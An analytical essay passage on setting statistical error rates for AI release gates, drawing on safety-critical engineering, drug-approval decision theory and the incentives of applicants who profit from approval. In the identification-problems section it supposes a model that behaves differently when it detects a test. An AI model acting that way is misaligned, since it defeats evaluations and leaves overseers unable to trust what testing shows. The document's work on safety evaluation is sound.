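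An analyst can meet the standard with 59 runs that all stay below the limit. If 5% of possible runs exceeded the limit, there would be only a 4.8% chance that all 59 stayed below it. But a good design, in which only 1% of possible runs exceed the limit, would still fail this test about 45% of the time.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It has four safety levels. For a system that works continuously, the strictest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and each level below allows ten times as many. The standard requires at least 70% confidence in the failure rates of individual hardware components and, on one route to compliance, more than 90% confidence in the failure rate of the whole safety function. For software with a record of failure-free operation, it includes a table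 of the hours needed for 95% and 99% confidence.

At the strictest level, the evidence required is 300 million hours for an α of 5% and 460 million hours for an α of 1%. Cutting α from 5% to 1% therefore takes about 50% more evidence, whereas cutting the tolerable failure rate by the same factor of five would take five times as much. A strict α adds comparatively little to the evidence required, and proof is infeasible because the tolerable failure rates are so low.

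### Why testing can't demonstrate such rates

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 340 years. Even after 100 million flight hours without a failure, an airline could claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below one failure in 33 million hours, which is about 30 times the one-in-a-billion limit.

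*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. If the software just met that requirement, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. The paper also examines ways to avoid such long tests.

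Butler and Finelli used records from six programs to test another approach, which is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Even if the trend had continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately, then use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

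A tester also cannot confirm that versions fail independently at the rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of three in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

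Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month, and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could cover the required billions of hours of operation. This is encouraging for AI, because a developer can send a model test prompts much faster than dangerous users arrive. But somebody must judge whether each answer is harmful, and the prompts have to be as good as those of a determined attacker.

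Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly found that engineers could make stronger claims by combining tests with other kinds of evidence, but that these claims often fell short of what was needed by several orders of magnitude. When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checked the answers could be trusted.

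They also objected when colleagues cited them as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They replied that the limit applies to a "(claim, confidence) pair" and depends on the system and the evidence. For example, 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, but a claim of less than one per 10,000 hours with only 26% confidence. A company that omits the confidence level can therefore claim a failure rate ten times lower from the same evidence.

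### What engineers rely on instead

Engineers usually calculate the final number instead of testing for it directly. They divide the system into parts whose failure rates they can measure, then draw a diagram, called a *fault tree*, of the combinations of failures that would cause a disaster. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing control is one in 10 billion per hour, well inside the limit. A manufacturer can check each pump's failure rate with about 300,000 hours of testing, spread over many units.

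The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If just 1% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire or a shared manufacturing fault, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to study what could disable several parts at once, including equipment being installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and shared errors in design or maintenance. Manufacturers also schedule inspections to find unnoticed failures in backup parts.

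Engineers also check against operating history, especially when a new design resembles an old one. For software, they rely heavily on careful development, including reviews, independent checks and sometimes mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was a reasonable way to build good systems but complained that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what failure rate its recommended practices achieve. Nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

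Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B could fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the one for a later British reactor design no more than once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini argued that when no one can prove a system meets its requirement, a regulator can refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement. They regarded the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk. They also criticised aviation's software standard of the time for requiring a very low failure rate but certifying software by methods that couldn't show it had been achieved.

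### Carrying the numbers into AI

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the most specific proposal for AI. It looks at how often other industries and countries would tolerate an accident that kills 1,000 or more people. In the survey it uses, the maximum ranged from one in 10,000 per year, which HSE set in 1991 and later tightened tenfold, to one in 10 billion per year, which the Czech Republic uses for hazardous facilities. The level that regulators consider broadly acceptable was usually 100 times lower than the maximum.

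They tentatively suggested that AI developers choose a figure from the maximum range as the threshold for their strictest safeguards, and one 100 times lower for the next level down. Both figures refer to the risk before safeguards, so they determine when protection is needed, whereas the British limits cap the risk that remains.

The proposal showed how lenient one company's thresholds might be. In 2023 Anthropic had suggested that its fourth safety level might begin when AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Without AI, the chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people is above 1% a year, by one estimate. To trigger the fourth level, AI would have to add a similar amount of risk, which is 100 times the loosest tolerance in the survey. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore recommend absolute limits, which don't rise when the world becomes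 more dangerous for other reasons.

Their range is too wide to settle a release decision, because its ends differ by a factor of a million. Such limits also usually apply to one hazardous site, so somebody would have to decide whether an AI limit covers a model, a company or the whole industry. The Concorde method suggests a way to divide a limit for the whole industry among models. If a government tolerated one such disaster in 10,000 years from all AI models together, and expected 50 models to be in use, each could have an equal share of one in 500,000 per year.

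*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation. They found that in all four industries, governments define acceptable risk, companies must show that they meet the definition, and inspectors keep checking, whereas AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves. New laws have changed that somewhat, but still leave developers to choose how much risk to accept.

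The comparison supports that division of work better than it supports any particular number. Of the four industries, only nuclear power and aviation make much use of limits on the probability of a disaster. Food regulators set limits on things like pesticide residues, and drug regulators weigh benefits against harms. Even within nuclear power, Behrens and Özcan report that the French threshold for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one, and that numerical thresholds matter less than ALARP in Britain.

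### Using a limit before anyone can verify it

The main objection to using these numbers for AI is that developers lack the failure records and component models that make the numbers usable in other industries. A reactor analyst can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but nobody knows how to divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and calculate the rate for the whole. A network's failures come from how it was trained, so they resemble software bugs more than worn-out pumps, and attackers can search for them. A developer can test the filters and monitors around a model separately, but one attack may defeat several of them. Most of the probabilities in a fault tree for an AI catastrophe would therefore be guesses.

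This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have shown that a model meets a limit of one in a million, but a weaker reason to have no limit. In 1973, staff at the NRC's predecessor suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years, two years before the first method for estimating a reactor's risk appeared. The NRC's advisory committee acknowledged in 1979 that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numerical goals would give that judgement a yardstick. Britain's categories of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk likewise apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable", according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*.

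An invented example shows how a developer could use an unverifiable limit. Suppose a government tolerates one successful biological attack in 10,000 years with the help of a given model. The developer guesses that ten people a year will seriously seek such help, and that each would have a 1% chance of success if the safeguards failed. To stay within the limit, the safeguards can fail in no more than one attempt in 1,000. If expert testers get past them in one attempt in 20, the estimated risk is 50 times the limit. Even if the developer has overestimated the danger tenfold, the risk is still five times the limit, so the developer knows enough to hold the model back.

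The limit is less useful when the estimated risk is close to it. If the safeguards failed in one attempt in 2,000, the estimated risk would be half the limit. A tenfold error could then put the true risk above or below the limit, so the decision would depend on the burden of proof.

People may also mistake the target for a measurement. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A developer that adopts a limit it can't yet verify should also publish the failure rate its evidence does support, along with the confidence level, next to that limit.

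## Deriving the error rate from the costs of each mistake

The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials lets companies choose the approval rule with the lowest expected cost, and a developer or regulator can set the error rate for AI release decisions in the same way. The calculation requires three inputs: the share of models that are unsafe, how bad it is to release an unsafe model compared with holding back a safe one, and how well the tests distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

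The idea is almost as old as hypothesis testing. Neyman and Pearson wrote in 1933 that the balance between the two errors "must be left to the investigator" (recounted in Kaivanto and Kwon, *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, 2015), but they gave no formula for choosing it. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out a general theory of such decisions in the 1940s, but most scientists went on using a 5% significance level.

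### From two costs to one rule

Let A be the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false refusal. The *loss ratio*, L, is A divided by R. With b as the base rate, a false approval has probability b × α and a false refusal has probability (1 − b) × β. The expected loss per model is therefore

b × A × α + (1 − b) × R × β

To make this sum as small as possible, take each possible test result separately. Suppose a certain result has probability u if the model is unsafe and s if it is safe. Approving every model with that result adds b × A × u to the expected loss, and refusing them all adds (1 − b) × R × s. Approval is the cheaper choice if the first amount is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

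s / u ≥ L × b / (1 − b)

The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the result favours "safe" over "unsafe". On the right, b / (1 − b) is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. So the gate should approve a model only when the likelihood ratio is at least k, which is L times those prior odds. If 10% of models are unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and if a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, k is 100/9, or about 11.

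Under this rule, α can't exceed 1/k, which is 9% in this example. Every result that leads to approval is at least k times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Adding up these probabilities shows that the chance of approving a safe model, 1 − β, is at least k × α. Since 1 − β is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so k × α can't exceed 1 either.

The rule also limits the chance that any particular approval is wrong. Approval is worthwhile only if the probability that the model is unsafe, given its test results, is at most 1/(1 + L). If L is 100, this limit is just under 1%.

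Kaur derives the same threshold for AI safety tests. If the odds before testing are even and L is 100, results justify approval only if they are at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If unsafe models answer 1% of prompts harmfully and safe ones 0.5%, a run of 915 prompts with no harmful answer is just enough. But a safe model would produce such a run only 1% of the time, so a developer who required one would refuse 99% of safe models and have almost the same expected loss as one who refused every model without testing. A developer therefore needs a test that safe models can be expected to pass, as well as a threshold for approval.

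### The same costs with better and worse tests

Suppose the tests produce a single score, with higher scores indicating a safer model. Scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 for unsafe models and d for safe ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The best pass mark is then d/2 + ln(k)/d, where α is the share of unsafe models that score above it and β is the share of safe models that score below it.

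The base rate in the table is still 10%. The last column shows the expected loss from 100 candidate models, measured in false refusals. When L is 100, one false approval counts as 100 false refusals.

| Distance between safe and unsafe models (d) | L | α | β | Loss per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.18% | 97% | 89 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.4% | 58% | 66 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.1% | 24% | 33 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.46% | 8% | 12 |
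| 3 | 10,000 | 0.006% | 80% | 78 |

The gate with the worst tests has the lowest α of the first four rows. A score that separates the groups by only one standard deviation can hardly ever provide elevenfold evidence of safety, so the best pass mark is one that almost no model reaches. Refusing all 100 models untested would produce 90 false refusals, and this gate improves on that by the equivalent of just one. A developer that reports an α of 0.18% may therefore have an excellent gate or a nearly useless one, and readers need β to tell which.

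As the tests improve over the first four rows, the best α rises and then falls. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, used signal detection theory, a method for setting pass marks that medical researchers have applied to diagnostic tests. They found that when the two expected costs are unequal, the mistake with the higher expected cost becomes more common and then rarer as the tests improve. In this example, that mistake is the false approval. A fixed α doesn't change with the quality of the tests. At a distance of 3, a fixed 5% would cost as much as 58 false refusals, against 33 for the best rule. At a distance of 1, it would cost as much as 117, which is more than refusing every model would cost.

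Better tests also make disagreements about costs matter less. At a distance of 3, raising L from 100 to 10,000 raises β from 24% to 80%. At a distance of 6, the same change raises β from 0.5% to 3.4%, so two people who disagree a hundredfold about how bad a false approval is could use nearly the same gate. When people can't agree on the costs, spending money on better tests may do more good than arguing further.

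### What to count as a cost

Each cost in the formula is the difference between the cost of the wrong decision and the cost of the right one in the same situation. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with 1991 figures for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a correctly diagnosed case cost $4,361, so the mistake added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear cost $63, so that mistake added $105. Missing a case was therefore about 17 times as costly as a false alarm. Dividing the total costs instead, $6,159 by $168, would wrongly give a ratio of about 37.

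The net harm of a false approval is the harm that releasing the AI model does minus the benefits it brings to legitimate users. The harm of a false refusal is the benefit people lose until a corrected version or a comparable model arrives. A model of drug approval by Fernanda Bravo, Taylor Corcoran and Elisa Long uses 14 disease-specific factors, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and one of them is the chance that a better treatment will soon come up for review. The same factor matters for AI, because when a developer releases a new model every few months, holding back a safe one may do the public little harm.

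The costs also depend on what happens to a model that fails the gate. Releasing it with stricter filters harms legitimate users less than withholding it, so L is higher and the best α is lower for the decision to require filters. A developer that makes both decisions needs a separate error rate for each.

### Drug approval rates for 25 diseases

The fullest attempt to derive error rates from costs comes from medicine. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the best α for trials of drugs against 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Montazerhodjat and Lo set out the method in a 2015 working paper with the same title.

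They measured the costs in health instead of money, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For each disease, they added its deaths to the years patients lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which they used as the cost per patient of rejecting a drug that works. For the cost of approving a useless drug with side effects, they applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07. They assumed that a drug has a 50% chance of working.

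The calculation sets both α and the size of the trial. A larger trial gives better evidence, but it exposes more participants to a drug that may be useless and delays a useful one for everybody else. The results below come from the 2015 version. The loss ratio in the third column, 0.07 divided by the severity, is the loss from approving a useless drug relative to the loss from rejecting a useful one.

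| Disease | Severity | L | Patients per arm | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the 2019 version, the best α is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the FDA's usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

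The 27.9% is high largely because the pancreatic cancer trial is small, so it doesn't directly measure how desperate the patients are. If the trial had as many patients as the prostate cancer one, the same costs would give a best α of about 5%. The 27.9% also assumes even odds that the drug works. If only one in ten such drugs worked, the best α for the trial at its actual size would fall to about 8%.

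Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find what kind of disease would justify a conventional trial. A trial with an α of 2.5% and a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug would be the best choice for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, lower than that of any of the 25 diseases they studied.

In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) weighted each mistake using patients' preferences instead of health statistics. The team, which included FDA staff and employees of device manufacturers, asked people with heart failure to choose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits. For a trial with 600 patients in each arm, the answers implied a best α of 3.2%. For patients more averse to risk, the best α could fall below 2.5%.

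The survey method could be used for AI, but a survey of users would measure only what they gain from an earlier release, not the harm a false approval could do to other people. The values of L in the table lie between 0.1 and 1.4, and L would be much higher for a model that could contribute to a disaster. The argument for approving more pancreatic cancer drugs on weak evidence therefore doesn't apply to AI models.

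### Who should make the value judgement

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements in their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the remaining uncertainty is small enough. How small it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner said we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the *argument from inductive risk*.

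Heather Douglas extended the argument in the 2000s to decisions that scientists make before they test a hypothesis, such as whether to record an ambiguous tissue sample as malignant. AI testers make similar decisions when they grade a model's answers. A grader could mark an answer that describes half of a dangerous procedure as either harmful or harmless, and a lenient grader makes every model look safer. If nobody corrects for this, the gate's true α rises even though its official pass mark stays the same.

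Kaivanto and Steel add that a person's actions can imply a value judgement they never made. They work out what a person would have to believe for a 5% threshold to be the best choice. Applied to a release gate with a base rate of 10% and tests that separate safe from unsafe models by two standard deviations, their method gives an L of about 33. A developer that adopted 5% out of habit would be acting as though releasing an unsafe model were only about 33 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Few developers would want to defend that ratio in public if the unsafe model could kill thousands of people.

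The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave others to decide what to do about it. Someone deciding whether to license a drug and someone deciding whether to study it further could then apply different thresholds to the same probability.

Rudner anticipated this answer and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that the probability is that high. Douglas's examples make the objection more concrete, since the grader's leniency also affects the reported probability. Jeffrey's proposal still suits a release gate where a public body sets the standard and others run the tests. The testers can report their grading rules and how many times more probable their results are for a safe model than for an unsafe one. The public body can set L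 and compare the evidence with the threshold.

### When one of the losses has no limit

If someone regards human extinction as infinitely bad, L is infinite, and the rule requires them to refuse every model that has any chance of causing extinction, whatever the test results. Someone who put an infinite value on the cures that AI might find would have to approve every model. If both losses are infinite, their ratio is undefined and the calculation gives no answer.

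Economists and psychologists use the term *protected values* for values that people refuse to trade against anything else. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, finds them on both sides of the debate about AI. The strongest versions of the precautionary principle ban an activity until science shows that it will do no damage, which amounts to requiring an α of zero. The opposite view is that speculative worries should never delay the concrete benefits of AI. People who hold these positions can't settle their disagreement by calculation, because neither side will trade the value it protects against the other's.

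Very large finite losses cause a subtler problem because they can make the best α depend heavily on a guess about a tiny probability. Suppose a false approval has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected deaths are 10 and 8,000, respectively. If a false refusal causes 80 deaths by delaying medical research, L is about 100. Nearly all of that figure comes from the one in a million chance, which is a guess. If the true chance is ten times lower, L is about 10, and if it is ten times higher, L is about 1,000. With a base rate of 10% and a distance of 3, the best α is 6.2% when L is 10 and 0.11% when L is 1,000.

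A regulator can avoid relying entirely on such a guess by treating catastrophe separately. It would first set an absolute limit on the chance of approving a model capable of causing one, much as safety engineers limit how often a reactor core may melt. It would then weigh ordinary harms and benefits to choose among the gates that stay within the limit. Somebody would still have to choose the limit by some other method, but a published limit would be easier to debate than an L of several thousand that depends on a hard-to-find number in a spreadsheet.

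### When to skip the tests

Weaker versions of the precautionary principle allow trade-offs. In the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the weak *innovation principle*, which industry groups began to promote in Europe in 2013, regulators should take full account of what society loses when they block a new technology. Kaivanto argues that the two are compatible, because both follow from the same calculation when the expected costs are lopsided enough.

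An expected cost is the cost of a mistake multiplied by the chance that it is the relevant one, so expected costs combine L with the base rate. When the expected cost of wrongly permitting a technology is far greater than that of wrongly refusing it, the best pass mark is so high that practically nothing reaches it. The regulator should then act at once rather than wait for more results, in line with the precautionary principle. In the opposite case, practically everything would pass, and the regulator should give permission. When neither expected cost is far greater, the best policy is to wait, monitor, and decide based on the evidence.

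The better the tests separate safe models from unsafe ones, the more lopsided the costs must be before testing becomes pointless. Suppose a regulator considers testing pointless if at least 99% of safe models and at least 99% of unsafe models would get the same verdict. With a base rate of 10% and a distance of 1, the regulator should refuse every model once L exceeds about 150, and approve every model if L is below about 0.5. With a distance of 3, it should refuse every model only when L is above roughly 870,000. Precaution is therefore a reasonable response to poor tests as well as to large dangers, and a developer that dislikes blanket restrictions has a reason to help improve the tests.

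When the distance is zero, test results carry no information, so the best policy is either to approve every model or to refuse every model. With a 10% base rate, a person should favour refusing them all if they put L above 9 and approving them all if they put it below 9. Kaivanto suggests that this helps explain political polarisation. People who stop trusting the experts who run the tests behave as though the distance were zero, so even small differences in how they weigh the costs can lead them to demand opposite policies.

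Kaivanto also counts the loss of future choices as a harm. A regulator that wrongly permits something irreversible loses the chance to decide later with better evidence. L should therefore be higher for a model whose weights anyone can download than for an identical model that stays on the developer's computers.

Precaution can also cause harm. When governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, some of the replacements turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals or many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. A regulator has to include such side effects when it weighs each mistake, and it can do so only after specifying what it would do instead of approving.

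Kaivanto is pessimistic about doing this for general-purpose AI models. Their uses are open-ended, and so are the ways naive or malicious people might misuse them, so nobody can list the costs of a mistake, let alone estimate them. This is a strong objection to any precise value of L, but a regulator can still use a minimum value. The ceiling on α, 1/k, falls as L rises. If a regulator can defend the claim that L is at least 1,000 and the base rate at least 10%, then α should be below 0.9%, however much larger the true costs are and whatever tests the developer uses.

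### When people disagree about the base rate

The prior odds count for as much as L does in the formula. Kaivanto and Steel show the effect of the prior odds with a test for tuberculosis, assuming that a missed case is 400 times as costly as a false alarm everywhere. The best rate of false alarms is 1.6% at the prevalence they use for the United States, 0.05%, but 78% in Lusaka province in Zambia, where prevalence was 0.87%.

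Developers have no such prevalence figures for unsafe models. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 1% and another puts it at 50%. With L at 100 and a distance of 3, the first should want an α of 6.6% and the second an α of 0.12%. Douglas has made a related objection to Bayesian methods in general, which is that more evidence may never bring people to agree if they disagree about how to interpret it as well as about the prior.

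Some of this uncertainty would remain however many tests a developer ran. *Personalized Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (2024), a set of slides by the economist Charles Manski, distinguishes imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from *identification problems*, which persist even in an unlimited sample. For example, if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more tests won't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

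*Minimax regret* is a way to choose the pass mark without a base rate. The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best decision available, given what was true. With one false refusal as the unit, the gate's expected regret is α × L if the model is unsafe and β if it is safe. The minimax-regret pass mark is the one that makes the larger of these as small as possible, which happens when they are equal.

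With L at 100 and a distance of 3, the expected regret is the same for safe and unsafe models when α is 0.37% and β is 37%. That regret is equivalent to 0.37 false refusals. The rule derived from a 10% base rate, which has an α of 1.1%, has an expected regret of 0.24 if the model is safe but 1.07 if it is unsafe. Minimax regret therefore does worse on safe models but protects against a wrong guess about the base rate. The two advisers could agree to use it without settling their dispute.

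Any pass mark is the best one for some base rate of unsafe models, but the base rate that matches minimax regret changes with the quality of the tests. At a distance of 3, the method implies that 25% of models are unsafe. At a distance of 1, it implies that only 6% are, and it allows an α of 0.91%, five times the level that a 10% base rate would justify. Poor tests are no reason to think that unsafe models are rarer, so a regulator that uses minimax regret should check the implied base rate and use a stricter pass mark if that rate looks too low. The method also still requires an estimate of L.

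In medicine, minimax regret can favour giving a new treatment to some patients and the old one to the rest, which limits the damage if either is worse. A staged release of an AI model similarly limits harms that grow with the number of users, but it offers less protection against a weapon that one user could build.

### Whose benefits go into the calculation

The developer knows most about what a release is worth, so it will usually supply the figure for the cost of a false refusal. Suppose a false refusal would delay a release and cost the developer $1 billion in revenue, but customers would spend $900 million of that on similar products from its rivals. The loss to society would then be about $100 million. Now suppose a false approval would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $2 billion through compensation and lost business. The ratio of the loss from a false approval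 to the loss from a false refusal is 2 for the developer and about 1,000 for society.

With a 10% base rate and a distance of 3, the best α is 16% for the developer and 0.11% for society. Both figures come from the same formula, and the developer can arrive at 16% using only accurate numbers, including its estimates of its own revenue and liability.

Regulators can err in the other direction. Kaivanto and Kwon discuss *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. An official who approves a dangerous model can expect more blame than one who delays a useful model, and so may set L too high. The two costs should therefore be published separately, with the assumptions behind each, so that people outside the company and the agency can see which losses were left out.

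## Adjusting the rate for applicants who profit from approval

The calculations so far have treated the base rate of unsafe models as fixed. But companies can see how strict the test is before they decide whether to apply for approval. A lenient test may attract unsafe models that their makers would otherwise have abandoned, so raising α can also raise the base rate.

### The break-even error rate

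Suppose a trial costs C, approval earns R, and a company knows that its product is bad. The product still passes with probability α, so the company's expected profit from running the trial is αR − C, which is positive when α is greater than C/R. To deter such companies, a regulator must therefore set α below C/R, as Tetenov (2016) showed in *An economic theory of statistical testing*.

The argument treats the cost of a trial like the price of a lottery ticket, which the company has to pay before it sees the results. The regulator has to announce α in advance and stick to it.

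Tetenov's lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) estimate the limit for drugs. Final-stage trials cost an average of $119.2 million per drug, and approval was worth about $802 million, so the limit is 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much as the average, which lowers their limit to 2.7%.

The error rate can be as high as 15% here because its purpose is to deter companies from testing useless drugs. If every company knew whether its drug worked, any α below C/R would keep every useless drug out of trials, so no approval would be wrong. Lowering α further would only cause more good drugs to be rejected.

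This reasoning suits a regulator who expects a very large number of bad proposals. Tetenov (2014) argues in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* that the supply of bad ideas may be almost unlimited, since anyone could invent thousands of worthless school reforms. Nobody can count the proposals that existing tests already deter. A regulator who thought bad proposals were less common would choose a somewhat higher α, accepting a few slightly harmful products to approve more good ones.

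### When companies are unsure of their own products

Most companies don't know for certain whether their product works. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to companies that have only a private opinion. A company that wants to make money runs a trial only if it thinks its chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that its product is bad and passes anyway is at most α. Dividing α by C/R shows that the share of approvals that go to bad products is at most αR/C.

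The regulator can use this limit without its own estimate of the base rate, because a company's willingness to pay for a trial gives some indication of how confident it is. Even if the companies' opinions are inaccurate, the expected share of false approvals stays within the limit as long as the companies, taken together, don't expect to lose money on their trials.

Bates and colleagues recommend setting α at roughly C/4R, which keeps the wrong share to 25% or less. They give three reasons:

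- α has to be below C/R, because companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidate drugs for every one that reaches a final-stage trial, and a lax test could bring many of those back.
- Rejecting a useful drug generally does more harm than approving a useless one, so society should tolerate a moderate share of wrong approvals. Here they rely on the cost estimates by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat.
- The limit of αR/C shows that α doesn't have to be far below C/R.

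They apply the formula to US drugs with a trial cost of $50 million. The table compares their recommendation with two simplified versions of FDA practice: the traditional pair of trials and a single, more persuasive trial.

| Profit from approval | C/R | C/4R | Largest wrong share, two trials (α = 0.0625%) | Largest wrong share, one trial (α = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 10% |
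| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.125% | 12.5% | no limit |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 0.0125% | no limit | no limit |

The two-trial rule is 20 times stricter than C/4R for a drug worth $1 billion, but five times too lenient for one worth $100 billion. In the second case, a company could expect to make about $13 million by testing a drug it knew was useless. The FDA's new default of one trial at 2.5% would be even more lenient. If testing cost the same and the confirmatory evidence screened out nothing, a company could expect to profit from testing any useless drug that could earn more than $2 billion.

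The share of approvals that are wrong can jump when α reaches C/R, the cost of a trial divided by the earnings from approval. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs 1 and approval earns 100. One company in 100 has a product with an 80% chance of working, and the other 99 have products that they know are useless. With α just below 1%, only the promising company applies, and about 2.6% of approvals are wrong. At 1%, the others can expect to break even. If they all apply, about 93% of approvals are wrong.

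The model assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a useful one after approval. In practice, insurers may refuse to pay for a useless drug and patients may sue, so Bates and colleagues expect the true share of wrong approvals to be lower than their limits.

### Risk-averse companies and less lucrative drugs

A company that dislikes risk won't pay for a trial that would only break even on average. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, calculate how much this helps the regulator. They assume a trial costs $200 million and the company starts with $5 billion. They also assume an approved drug earns $800 million if it is useless and between $1 billion and $50 billion if it works.

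For a drug at the top of that range, the two-trial rule limits the wrong share to 13.5% if the company is indifferent to risk and to 5.1% if it is highly risk-averse. With a single trial and an α of 0.5%, the limits are 56% and 31%. For a drug worth $1 billion, the two-trial rule limits the wrong share to about 0.25%, and even an α of 5% limits it to about 20%. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest the FDA might consider looser levels for less lucrative drugs. They warn that a regulator who underestimates companies' risk aversion could set α so low that nobody applies.

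A regulator may not notice that its test is too strict, because its records don't include products that companies never submitted. Hossain, Chen and Chen count these missing products as false refusals in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025). In their model, companies also choose the size of the trial. Below a critical value of α, no company with an ineffective drug applies, so lowering α further only keeps out effective drugs. They find that 5% is about right for drugs with typical revenue, but the critical value for a cancer drug earning about $5 billion is between 10% and 20%.

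Under the assumptions of Bates and colleagues, C/R for a $5 billion drug would be only 1%. Much of the gap arises because Bates and colleagues count the cost of the final trials as C, whereas Hossain and colleagues include research and development, which brings the typical fixed cost of a cancer drug to about $650 million. C should be the amount the company can still save by giving up. Before development starts, that includes the research budget, but by the final trial the company has already spent it.

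### A $5 million evaluation and $5 billion in revenue

The same formula gives a much lower ceiling for AI. Suppose evaluating a model costs $5 million and approval brings in $5 billion in revenue. C/R is then 0.1%. With any higher α, a developer would profit on average from submitting a model it knew to be unsafe. C/4R would be 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

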